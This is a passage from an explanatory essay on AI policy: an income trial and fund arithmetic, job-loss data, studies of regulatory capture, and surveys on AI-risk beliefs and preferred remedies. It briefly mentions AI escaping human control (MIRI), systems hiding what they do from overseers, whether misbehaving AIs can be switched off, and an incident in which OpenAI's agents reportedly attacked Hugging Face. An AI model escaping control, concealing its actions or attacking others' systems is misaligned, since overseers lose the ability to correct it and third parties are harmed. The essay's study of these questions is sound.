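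In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had proposed giving 5 per cent of OpenAI to a US fund, with other AI companies giving similar stakes. *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США* (Сизов, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that the gift was meant to secure good relations with the administration and avoid a political backlash. *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* (Free Press Journal) reports that the company had discussed the plan with White House officials for over a year.

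Giving away 5 per cent of a company costs its shareholders money. But a government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money whenever it blocked one of the company's models, and so would every voter who received a dividend. The fund could therefore make people a little safer from unemployment but make it harder to protect them from AI's other dangers.

### The OpenResearch trial

Altman's 2016 project became the largest American trial of a guaranteed income in decades. OpenResearch, the non-profit that grew out of the project, worked with university economists. OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million paid to participants, according to the University of Toronto.

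Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues published the trial's employment results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) and revised them in 2025. The trial enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low incomes in parts of Texas and Illinois. From November 2020, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month for three years, while the other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. The average household had earned about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised its income by about 40 per cent.

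Compared with the people who got $50:

- Recipients' yearly income, leaving out the payments, was about $1,800 lower.
- The share of recipients in the labour market was 3.9 percentage points lower.
- Recipients worked one to two hours less each week, and their partners cut their hours by about as much.
- They spent most of the time they gained on leisure.
- They did not find better jobs, and there was no clear increase in the number who started a business or completed a degree.
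- They reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

In 2016 Altman asked whether people would "sit around and play video games" or create new things, and whether they would be happier. The trial's results were fairly discouraging on both questions, although Vivalt and colleagues point out that people clearly valued the time off, since they gave up income for it. The researchers registered their analysis in advance and published results that didn't favour basic income, which is good evidence that the trial was a real test.

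OpenResearch's trial tested basic income as a remedy for poverty, not for job losses caused by AI. Employment rose from 58 to 72 per cent among recipients during the trial, and from 59 to 74 per cent in the comparison group, according to *Key Findings*. So most people who wanted a job could find one. If a call-centre worker in Dallas used the money to leave a bad job and take two months off, the trial would count those months as lost work. If AI had already replaced everyone in the call centre, the money could not have caused the worker to leave, and the economy would have lost nothing because of the payment.

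The benefits could differ too. An extra $1,000 a month helped people, most of whom also earned wages. It would do much less for someone who had to live on it, and it might not make up for losing the companionship and status that come with a job. But it might also prevent far more hardship than it did in 2022, when people had other income.

A small trial also can't show what happens when everybody gets the money. In *On the UBI Paper*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the philanthropist John Arnold, who calls such trials "Lucky Few Basic Income" because they pay too few people to affect prices. If every tenant in Dallas received $1,000 a month, landlords might raise the rent. The economist Ernie Tedeschi adds that people may behave differently if they trust the payments to last for life. Donors funded the trial, whereas a national scheme would have to raise the money from an economy where many people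 no longer paid tax on wages.

### What the payments would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $12,000 a year, as in the trial, would cost $3.24 trillion. That is nearly half of the $7 trillion federal budget that Crews cites and roughly a tenth of US GDP, at the lower end of Altman's 2017 target.

That figure overstates what the payments would cost today. Many people with good salaries would receive $12,000 and pay $12,000 more in tax, leaving them no better or worse off. But they could pay that tax only while they had salaries, and OpenAI warns in its paper that AI could destroy much of the revenue from taxes on wages. The more wage income AI eliminated, the more of the $3.24 trillion would have to come from AI companies and their owners.

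A wealth fund would need to be enormous to pay for a basic income. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in June, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). A fund with a 5 per cent stake would hold $42.5 billion. If it paid out 4 per cent of that each year, every adult would get about $6.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-off tax of 50 per cent on the shares of major AI companies, to create a fund worth $7 trillion. At the same payout rate, the fund would pay each adult about $1,040 a year, less than the $1,606 that Alaska's fund paid in 2019. To pay each adult $1,000 a month, a fund would need $81 trillion, almost 40 times as much as Norway's, which is the largest in the world at $2.1 trillion, according to The Fulcrum. If the public owned only 5 per cent of the AI companies, the companies would have to be worth $1,620 trillion for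 the public's share to reach $81 trillion. That is roughly ten times the value of all listed companies today.

Altman could reply that AI will make the economy grow enormously and that a fund can start small. Both may be true, but the 5 per cent stake would then protect people only if the growth came before the job losses. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* objects that the offer either assumes extraordinary success or is far too small to cover the damage.

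### Job losses so far and the alternatives

By late 2026 there was no mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 that companies had blamed on AI. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. Goldman also estimated that building data centres had added 319,000 construction jobs.

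There are clearer signs of trouble among office workers. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicts, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). They attributed the gap to companies not hiring, rather than to layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause. Call centres, where AI chatbots are an obvious substitute for staff, employed 5.3 per cent fewer people worldwide than at their peak in December 2023, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). So the threat may well have begun, but mostly in a form that is hard to see or attribute to AI.

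This matters for choosing between basic income and its alternatives, which also have histories:

- Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and has to take a worse-paid one. The economists Lori Kletzer and Robert Litan proposed it in 2001 for displaced workers in general, and the next year Congress enacted a version limited to jobs lost to foreign trade. OpenAI now includes it among its temporary safety nets.
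- Under a job guarantee, the government employs anyone who wants work. Sanders has supported one for years. Gale points out that a guarantee at $7.25 an hour is a very different policy from one at $15.
- Wage subsidies add to the pay of people in low-paid jobs. Gale calls them the classic solution among economists and would combine them with a basic income, which he supported even without AI.
- Capital ownership appeals to OpenAI, Sanders and President Trump, who had already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM before discussing one in OpenAI.

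If the main problem were layoffs, wage insurance would be a good and fairly cheap answer, since it helps only people who have lost income. But graduates who can't find a first job have no previous wage to insure, and a wage subsidy doesn't help them until they are hired. A job guarantee or a basic income would reach them. The job guarantee would cost less than a basic income while few people needed it, but the government would have to find useful work that AI couldn't do more cheaply.

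Ownership fits best if the problem is that profits are replacing wages across the whole economy, which the 2026 figures don't yet show. Sanders's version also conflicts with his plan to pause data centre construction, which would lower the value of the shares in his fund. Both plans would limit the wealth and power of large companies, an aim he had long before AI became an issue.

OpenAI's temporary safety nets could adapt to either kind of job loss, but only if the government chose the right measure to trigger them. In November 2026, the unemployment rate would probably not have triggered them, but white-collar hiring might already have.

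## What documents and interviews show about how proposals are justified

The histories of the five remedies rely heavily on a few prominent people and companies that may not be typical. Other researchers have studied thousands of public comments, dozens of government documents and hours of testimony, or have interviewed people who work on AI policy. Their studies cover many more proposals, though in less depth. In several studies, the researchers looked for regulatory capture, which could explain why a remedy that suits the threat badly persists.

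### Who gives regulators evidence

When a US federal agency plans a rule or wants information, it usually invites written comments from the public. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence cited in such comments on AI. The researchers collected comments from 40 dockets, the public files for these requests, at ten agencies. Removing duplicates and anything shorter than two pages left 2,664 comments. They then used a language model to extract the citations and tested it against comments they had annotated by hand.

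At the same length, comments from businesses contained less than half as many citations as comments from universities, civil society groups or government bodies. Only individuals cited less. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. These findings don't fit one theory of capture, in which companies gain control over regulators by supplying more technical information than anyone else can.

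Companies may leave some of this work to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did. Tran and colleagues also didn't count the references in reports that people attached to their comments. But only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, so this omission probably doesn't explain the difference.

The result counts against one form of capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with evidence through public comments. It is much weaker evidence about lobbying, testimony or the media, where companies have large advantages. Comments may have little effect anyway. Tran and colleagues mention a study of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, who found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

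They had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work. Just 38 commenters accounted for 54.8 per cent of these citations: 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

This looks more like the work of instrument constituencies than of a single industry, since an organisation that has promoted a policy for years will have many of its own publications to cite. But an organisation that has studied a danger for years will too. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether the 38 recommended the same remedies on dockets about different problems, and the data don't include recommendations.

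The same gap weakens the study's main distinction, which comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke. Issue advocates use evidence to narrow the choice to a favoured policy, while honest brokers use it to keep a range of policies open. Tran and colleagues describe businesses as issue advocates and civil society groups as honest brokers, because the civil society groups cited every kind of source more often. But they also suggest that these groups draw on "whatever sources support their position", which is what an issue advocate does. A group that wants licences for AI developers could cite a court case, a government report and ten research papers that all favour licences.

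### How companies influence AI policy

Much of what companies do to influence policy happens in private, so Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked people who might have seen it. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. They didn't approach anyone who was working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The experts most often named these channels of influence:

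- Agenda-setting, or influencing which issues policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews.
- Advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13.
- Academic capture, or influencing the researchers whom policymakers rely on, came up in ten.
- Information management, or shaping what policymakers get to know, came up in nine.
- Status, which makes policymakers more receptive to people from the industry, came up in seven.
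- Media capture also came up in seven.

These figures count the interviews that mentioned a channel and don't measure how well it works. The interviewer had also shown the experts a table of possible channels, which probably reminded them of some they would otherwise have left out.

Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none at all. The usual accusation against Altman after his 2023 testimony was instead that large companies want strict rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI's later opposition to compulsory vetting fits the experts' fear better than it fits the accusation.

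Most of the experts also didn't believe that industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues call it capture only when industry influence produces a policy that harms the public interest, so heavy lobbying alone isn't enough. This standard is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about what the public interest requires. The experts named 14 different goals for regulation, and preventing harm was the only one that came up in most interviews.

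Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched news articles published around major international AI events and identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. The most common were influencing how people understand AI, and evading existing laws or interpreting them in disputed ways. Companies and governments often defended such conduct by saying that regulation stifles innovation. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares these methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries.

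The two studies disagree partly because they count different things. If a company persuades reporters that a proposed rule is unworkable, that could count as a capture mechanism whether or not the government drops the rule. Wei and colleagues would also want to know whether the government dropped it because of the company, and whether the public was worse off. The news articles are good evidence that companies try to influence policy in many ways, but weaker evidence of how often they succeed.

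The importance of agenda-setting in the interviews is most relevant to the question of where remedies come from. A company that can influence which dangers politicians worry about has less need to promote a remedy that fits badly, because it can draw attention to the dangers that its preferred remedy addresses. Khan suspected OpenAI of doing this when it limited "safety" to catastrophic risks.

Companies can also use safety techniques to influence regulation. In 2003, the legal scholar Tim Wu argued that the makers of file-sharing programs had designed them to get around copyright law. Yew and Judge (2025) build on his argument in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, arguing that AI companies can similarly use encryption or artificially generated data to avoid privacy rules. Companies can also point to their model evaluations as a reason to rely on voluntary standards.

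One of their examples is Amodei's 2024 response to California's bill SB 1047. He wrote that the "nascency" of the science of evaluating AI was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". This argument would have suited Anthropic, which wanted to avoid rigid rules. But someone who cared only about safety might also have opposed a law that required unreliable tests. Anthropic's later request for compulsory evaluations suggests it wasn't using the immature science as a permanent excuse.

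Yew and Judge chose their examples to explain how a safety technique can weaken regulation. They don't estimate how often this happens or argue that the techniques fail to protect people. A company could adopt encryption mainly to protect its customers and still benefit when investigators can't read the messages.

### Matching problems to solutions

Government strategies usually set out both problems and solutions, so they should show how well the solutions fit the problems. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Schiff examined 63 documents on AI that the US government had published between 2016 and 2020 and listed as strategically important. He labelled paragraphs across about 2,300 pages by the problems and solutions they discussed, then interpreted the results using the multiple streams framework.

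Four types made up 53 per cent of all the solutions mentioned: cooperation, mostly between government and industry; AI research and adoption; better access to data; and a more skilled workforce. Governments had long used similar measures to promote other technologies, which makes them likely standing solutions. Some also followed directly from the stated problem. If a country has too few AI engineers, for example, it makes sense to train more.

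But a problem can be described in a way that builds in a fit like this. Data access and workforce skills appear in Schiff's lists of both problems and solutions, and the most common problem was the need to realise AI's benefits. If an agency says the problem is too little AI research, more research will naturally look like the answer. A close match between problem and remedy is good evidence for the problem-first account only if we can describe the problem without mentioning the remedy.

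The solutions proposed in the documents didn't match the problem of inequality. Inequality or inclusion came up in 28 of the 63 documents, but hardly any called for a stronger safety net or redistributive taxes. Ethics in general came up in 57 but was the main theme of only 12, while innovation was the main theme of 40.

Schiff suggests that agencies interpreted broad ethical goals through the tools they already had. For instance, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was comfortable addressing the safety and cybersecurity of self-driving cars, but not inequality across society. We would expect this if expertise determines which remedies people propose. Another, simpler explanation is that Congress never gave the agency the power to redistribute income. The White House and Congress have more choice, but most of the documents came from the executive branch, and none was later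 than 2020. Schiff also labelled all the paragraphs alone, and another researcher might have sorted some of them differently.

People can also rule out a remedy before comparing it with the others. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped the statements into themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses and senators often shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead its development.

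The belief that nobody can stop AI matters most here because it makes a pause look pointless. Two of the witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter asking for a pause. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, said of the idea, "I don't think it's going to happen." He treated the fact that companies were racing ahead as a reason not to consider stopping them, rather than comparing remedies by asking whether a pause would do more harm than good.

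Leach argues that senators took these beliefs from the industry, but the quotations don't establish this. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle, two hearings before Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, used the same image. The witnesses were also more varied than Leach suggests. Eight of the 21 were technology executives at the time, and others included academics, media executives and a state official.

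Blumenthal believed AI was inevitable, yet he was one of the senators who proposed licences for advanced models, so the belief didn't commit him to weak regulation. Leach doesn't count how often each belief came up, so we can't tell from the study whether Blumenthal was unusual.

Groups also differ in their beliefs about AI's future and in the remedies they recommend. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps: MIRI's account of the danger from superintelligent AI, a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies harm to marginalised communities.

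| Text | What the writers fear | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2025 | AI that escapes human control and kills everyone | An international "off switch" for AI development |
| Andreessen, 2023 | Stagnation caused by regulation and pessimism | Free markets and faster development |
| DAIR, 2022 | Technology that deepens existing injustice | Community control, and the right to refuse harmful systems |

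Each remedy fits the fear it accompanies, as the problem-first account predicts, but a single text can't show which came first, because the same worldview could produce both. Someone who already distrusts government may be quick to see regulation as the main danger, and someone who wants to redistribute power may pay most attention to the harm that powerful companies do.

MIRI's earlier commitment to technical research shows that the same fear can lead to different remedies, depending on what people think will work. Oldenburg and Papyshev would have missed this by looking only at the 2025 text. They also chose manifestos, whose writers tend to present their views as more unified than they are. They acknowledge that they haven't explained how such ideas reach policymakers.

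They conclude that each of the three camps treats the future as largely fixed unless people adopt its own remedy, and they recommend a flexible, experimental approach instead. This diagnosis conveniently supports their own recommendation. It fits DAIR's text poorly, since DAIR explicitly rejects the idea that AI's development is inevitable.

### Borrowed and orphaned remedies

Advocates sometimes say openly that they borrowed a remedy. In the Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, written while the EU AI Act was still a draft, the non-profit endorses three ideas that other people had proposed for the harms AI was already causing:

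1. Developers should be legally liable for the harm their systems cause.
2. Regulators should examine how companies develop general-purpose AI, including the data they use to train it.
3. People should be able to override the decisions of high-risk systems.

The first two proposals came from the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, and the third came from the draft Act. The Center for AI Safety argues that all three would also reduce the larger dangers it was founded to address. It adds that agreement between the two groups of researchers would make the proposals easier to pass.

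This is direct testimony that the remedies existed before the centre adopted them. But the centre took them from people with different worries, so they weren't its own standing solutions. It had also looked for a connection between the remedies and its own problem. For example, it suggested that a person overseeing a hazardous system could detect the danger and switch the system off.

Some of these proposals are more closely connected to the problem than others. Human oversight works if the system acts slowly enough for someone to notice a mistake and doesn't hide what it is doing. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful before harm occurs. The argument about training data is the weakest. The centre says closer scrutiny would slow the dangerous pace of AI research, but this would be a side effect of rules meant to deal with bias and copyright. Someone who set out to slow AI research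 would probably choose a more direct method.

Other remedies have the opposite problem, because people have proposed them for AI but nobody is promoting them. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of essays that appeared in 2025 under the pen name Mass_Driver, calls these "orphaned" policies. The author had worked for the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate. The fifth essay lists 11 measures that nobody had developed far enough for a government or company to adopt, including:

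- a promise by the US government not to prosecute AI companies under competition law for agreeing on minimum safety standards
- a hotline between the United States and China for AI emergencies
- a clause in companies' founding documents that would share most of the profits from transformative AI with the rest of humanity
- compulsory insurance for the developers of the most advanced models.

When a remedy has no advocates, that is evidence about how other remedies got theirs. If people chose remedies only by how well they reduced the danger, equally useful measures should attract roughly equal support. On the solution-first account, a measure also needs someone who is already committed to it. Compulsory audits, for example, would create years of work for auditors, while a promise not to prosecute might take a lawyer a few weeks to write and would create little work after that. If both would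 reduce the danger equally but only audits have a campaign behind them, something other than the danger has influenced which measure people support.

The list doesn't show this pattern clearly, though. Insurers would presumably profit from compulsory insurance, yet the author found nobody who had worked out how much cover a developer should need. A measure can also have no advocates because it is a bad idea. A hotline would achieve little if China refused to answer it, and some proposals look promising until someone works out the details. Before treating a policy's lack of advocates as evidence, we would need people with no stake in the policy to judge how well it addresses the threat.

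The author had a stake in the diagnosis. The Center for AI Policy drafted model legislation, and the series recommends moving money and jobs from research to advocacy, so the diagnosis supports the kind of work the author already did. Some of the measures were less neglected than the word "orphaned" suggests. The essay includes strict liability, for example, although the author mentions several organisations and scholars who had proposed changes to liability law. There was no bill ready for each state to adopt. By late 2026 a new liability rule had reached Congress in the draft SAFE AI Act, so at least one idea close to those on the list had found supporters.

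### Justifying a remedy and choosing it

Most of this evidence is what people said or wrote for an audience, often after they had made up their minds. Suppose a minister gives two officials a month to propose a response to a recent AI accident. The first takes an audit rule that a colleague drafted for banks, checks that it might have prevented the accident, and spends the rest of the month writing the case for it. The second compares ten remedies and decides audits are best. Both reports could begin with the accident, cite the same research and recommend the same rule. A researcher who had only the reports would probably classify both as problem-first.

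Interviews don't fully solve this. The experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues were describing companies they didn't work for, and even the first official might sincerely remember the accident as the reason for the rule. Early drafts and private messages, such as the 2016 email in which Ilya Sutskever discussed how open OpenAI should be, would be more useful. Outsiders rarely see such records, so they usually know how someone defended a remedy but have to infer how that person chose it.

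## What surveys and experiments show about beliefs and preferred remedies

Surveys can show whether people who fear the same danger favour the same remedy, but not how someone first came to favour it. In experiments, researchers can try to change how much people fear the danger and see whether their preferred remedy changes too. They can also change the proposed remedy and see whether people still believe in the danger.

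People can share a fear and want different remedies. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Three years later their companies asked for different regulators. Surveys have also asked people whether they agree with the statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of American voters agreed with it in 2023, as did about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Because the statement doesn't name a remedy, these polls measure only concern about the risk.

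### Surveys of experts

Experts support some remedies so widely that surveys can't show whether the more worried among them support those remedies more. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 98 per cent agreed that leading developers should have outsiders audit their models. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) also describes broad expert support for regulation in earlier surveys.

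In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found more variation by asking when people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The options ranged from "never" to "as fast as possible". Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at a large machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10 per cent) replied.

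When experts wanted AGI was related to how dangerous they thought it was. Those who wanted it soon agreed more strongly that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (an average of 3.4 out of 5) than those who never wanted it (1.8). The problem-first account predicts this, since someone who thinks mistakes are easy to reverse has less reason to wait. Field describes the link between timing and fear as one of the strongest in the survey, but doesn't adjust it for where people work, and opinions about the danger differed greatly between types of job.

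| Average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

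Safety researchers were much more worried than people in industry, but both groups thought safety work was worthwhile, and their support for this very general remedy was almost equal. Fewer than a dozen respondents were safety researchers, however, and most of those came from the fellowship programme where Field did the research, so the first column may mainly reflect that programme's views.

A person's job could also explain both their fear and their preferred timing. Someone who works on AI safety has worried colleagues and would benefit professionally from a longer preparation period. But they may have chosen the job because they were already worried.

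*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public about AI that might have feelings or experiences of its own, and the two groups differed over who should act. The public favoured passing regulation now, averaging 0.81 on a scale where zero is neutral, while the researchers averaged −0.09. But the researchers wanted developers to introduce safeguards now, averaging 0.79. They apparently took the risk seriously enough to want action, but preferred their own profession to take it. This may be because they know better than the public what a law could achieve, or because they don't want one applied to their work.

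People's survey answers can also depend on what they think is possible. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) avoided this problem by asking European experts separately how desirable and how likely various policies were. Most considered strong global governance of AI highly desirable but much less likely. If the survey had only asked them to pick a remedy, some who preferred a treaty might have picked a national law because they thought a treaty was unlikely.

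### Surveys of the public

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults, recruited through online panels to match the census. It measures perceived risk by combining answers to four questions, including whether AI is likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm the respondent personally. It compares this measure with support for slowing AI development and for banning some kinds of AI.

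The correlation between worry and support was 0.60 for slowing AI and 0.64 for bans, where 1 would be a perfect match. Much of the link remained after the researchers adjusted for demographics, political orientation, exposure to AI, and trust in governments, companies and AI itself. For each standard deviation increase in worry (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary), support rose by 0.49 standard deviations for slowing AI and 0.59 for bans. Political orientation made no significant difference once they accounted for worry.

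So frightened people wanted restrictions, whatever their politics, but the study is less informative about which ones. Average support was nearly the same, between 4.64 and 4.82 out of 7, for bans on AI smarter than people, on data centres large enough to train it, and on robots or AIs with feelings. These bans address different dangers. Someone who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone has a clear reason to ban it, but much less reason to ban an AI because it can feel pain. Bullock and colleagues averaged support for the three bans into one score, which hides whether different fears went with different bans.

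In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between pairs of proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and worked at either the national or international level. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

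People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This effect was about four times as large as that of either of the other features. The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally. People who generally favoured international cooperation, even at some cost to national sovereignty, more strongly preferred international regulation of AI. Left-right ideology made no difference to preferences on any of the three features.

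People's fear of AI therefore predicted how much they cared about safety, and how internationalist they already were predicted which institution they wanted to provide it. The first finding is close to a truism, since someone who thinks AI is dangerous will want it to be safe. The preference for international bodies looks more like a standing solution, because internationalists would presumably want such bodies for other problems too.

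But people's preferences also depended on the danger. The experiment asked about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. International regulation was more popular for warfare, where one country's weapons threaten another. People preferred government to company control in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference in the workplace. Someone who wanted international regulation whatever the problem wouldn't answer this way. This is some of the better evidence for the problem-first account, although the differences were modest and the experiment didn't include specific remedies such as licences or limits on compute.

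National interest may also affect which remedies people prefer. Respondents in five of the countries preferred international regulation, but Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. China and the United States would have the most to lose from an international body that limited the leading AI companies.

None of these correlations shows that a fear led someone to favor a remedy. Suppose a woman has distrusted large companies since she lost her savings in a bank collapse. She fears AI because she expects AI companies to be careless, and she wants the government to restrict them, as she would any large company. Her fear and her remedy match, but both come from her distrust. Asking whether she is liberal or conservative might not reveal that distrust. She could also have wanted the restrictions first and noticed the danger later.

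### Trying to change people's fears

Researchers could rule out such explanations by changing the fears of randomly chosen people, but experts' fears about AI are hard to change. Field gave each expert one of four texts to read, ranging from a vivid account of AI in the near future to an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. Their opinions hardly changed, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect.

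Eight weeks of discussion didn't achieve much more. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, released by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts tried to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The worried experts were recruited through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

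At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried expert gave 25 per cent. By the end, the sceptics' median had risen to 0.12 per cent and the worried experts' had fallen to 20 per cent, which narrowed the gap by about a fifth. Many participants said they had changed their minds for reasons other than the arguments.

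The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. They didn't disagree much about the near future either. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found about events before 2030 would, on average, close only about 5 per cent of the gap. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100.

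They disagreed about what would happen after that. The median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts started from the fact that many animals died out after humans arrived, and were more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments.

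This makes the problem-first account harder to test. A worried expert might reason carefully from a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe to a halt in AI development, but that estimate may come partly from a general outlook that argument can't easily change. The project summary doesn't include participants' preferred remedies, so we can't tell whether those who changed their estimates also changed their minds about what to do.

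Small changes of mind also occur in debates outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that only about 34 per cent of researchers who had worked with their opponents on other questions reported a clear change in belief. The AI sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory. They made their forecasts in 2023, three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and might well give higher estimates now.

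Members of the public seem easier to influence. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Heinrich and Witko (2024), whom Bullock and colleagues cite, found that describing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulating it among people who knew more about technology. This is evidence that a fear can increase support for a remedy, but regulation isn't an obvious answer to unemployment. We would have learned more if participants could have chosen wage insurance or a basic income instead.

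### When the remedy changes the fear

People can also doubt a problem because they dislike the remedy associated with it. Campbell and Kay gave this tendency its name in *Solution Aversion* (2014). They thought it might explain why American Republicans were more sceptical than Democrats about climate change, since the best-known remedies involve taxes and regulation.

In one experiment, participants all read the same scientific statement about how much temperatures would rise, together with a randomly assigned policy response. When the response was a carbon tax or other regulation, 22 per cent of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted. When it relied on the free market and new technology, 55 per cent agreed. The policy response made no difference to Democrats' answers.

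The gap of 33 percentage points is large, but as IFLScience noted, it suggests that the remedy made no difference to about two thirds of the Republicans. The tendency wasn't limited to one party. In a fourth study, about crime, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. Campbell's explanation, in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), was that the cure can feel more immediately threatening than the problem.

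The solution-first account of AI proposals depends on the opposite tendency, accepting a problem because one likes its remedy. The difference between 22 and 55 per cent doesn't show whether this happens, because the prospect of regulation may have made Republicans doubt the science, or the prospect of a free-market remedy may have made them more willing to accept it. To separate the two effects, researchers need a group that is shown no remedy.

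*Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, by Dan Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, reports an experiment with about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. One group read a news story in which scientists called for stricter limits on emissions. A second read a story in which scientists called for geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the environment to offset climate change. The third, a control group, read about traffic lights. Everyone then judged the same article, which warned that the climate would be harder to stabilise than scientists had thought.

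The researchers compared people who value free enterprise and established authority with people who value equality and community. The two groups disagreed less about the article after reading about geoengineering than after reading about emission limits, because supporters of free enterprise found the article more credible and supporters of equality found it less credible. Each group trusted the evidence more when it came with a remedy that suited its values.

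However, the geoengineering group was about as divided as the group that read about traffic lights. This suggests that a disliked remedy can increase disagreement, but there is little sign that a welcome one reduces it below its usual level. The remedies also had less effect on people's wider beliefs, and the gap between the two sides over the danger of climate change didn't differ significantly between the three groups. These results are much weaker than the 33-point gap in Campbell and Kay's experiment, and they came from a larger sample.

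The researchers published a revised version as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015). Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that its conclusion rested on a false premise because the story portrayed geoengineering unrealistically. The scientists in the story called geoengineering more effective than stricter emissions limits, so people may have responded to the promise of an easy solution, which a real remedy might not offer.

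A senator who associates the danger of AI with licences and a worldwide halt might similarly dismiss it, but take it seriously if the proposed remedy were a larger budget for cyber defence. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the remedies at random, but they measured which proposal people chose, not whether the remedies changed people's fear of AI. Their finding that ideology made no difference suggests that in 2025 most people didn't yet connect the danger with one side's remedies. If so, solution aversion would have had little effect, but that could change as parties take positions on AI.

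### Which dangers make people act

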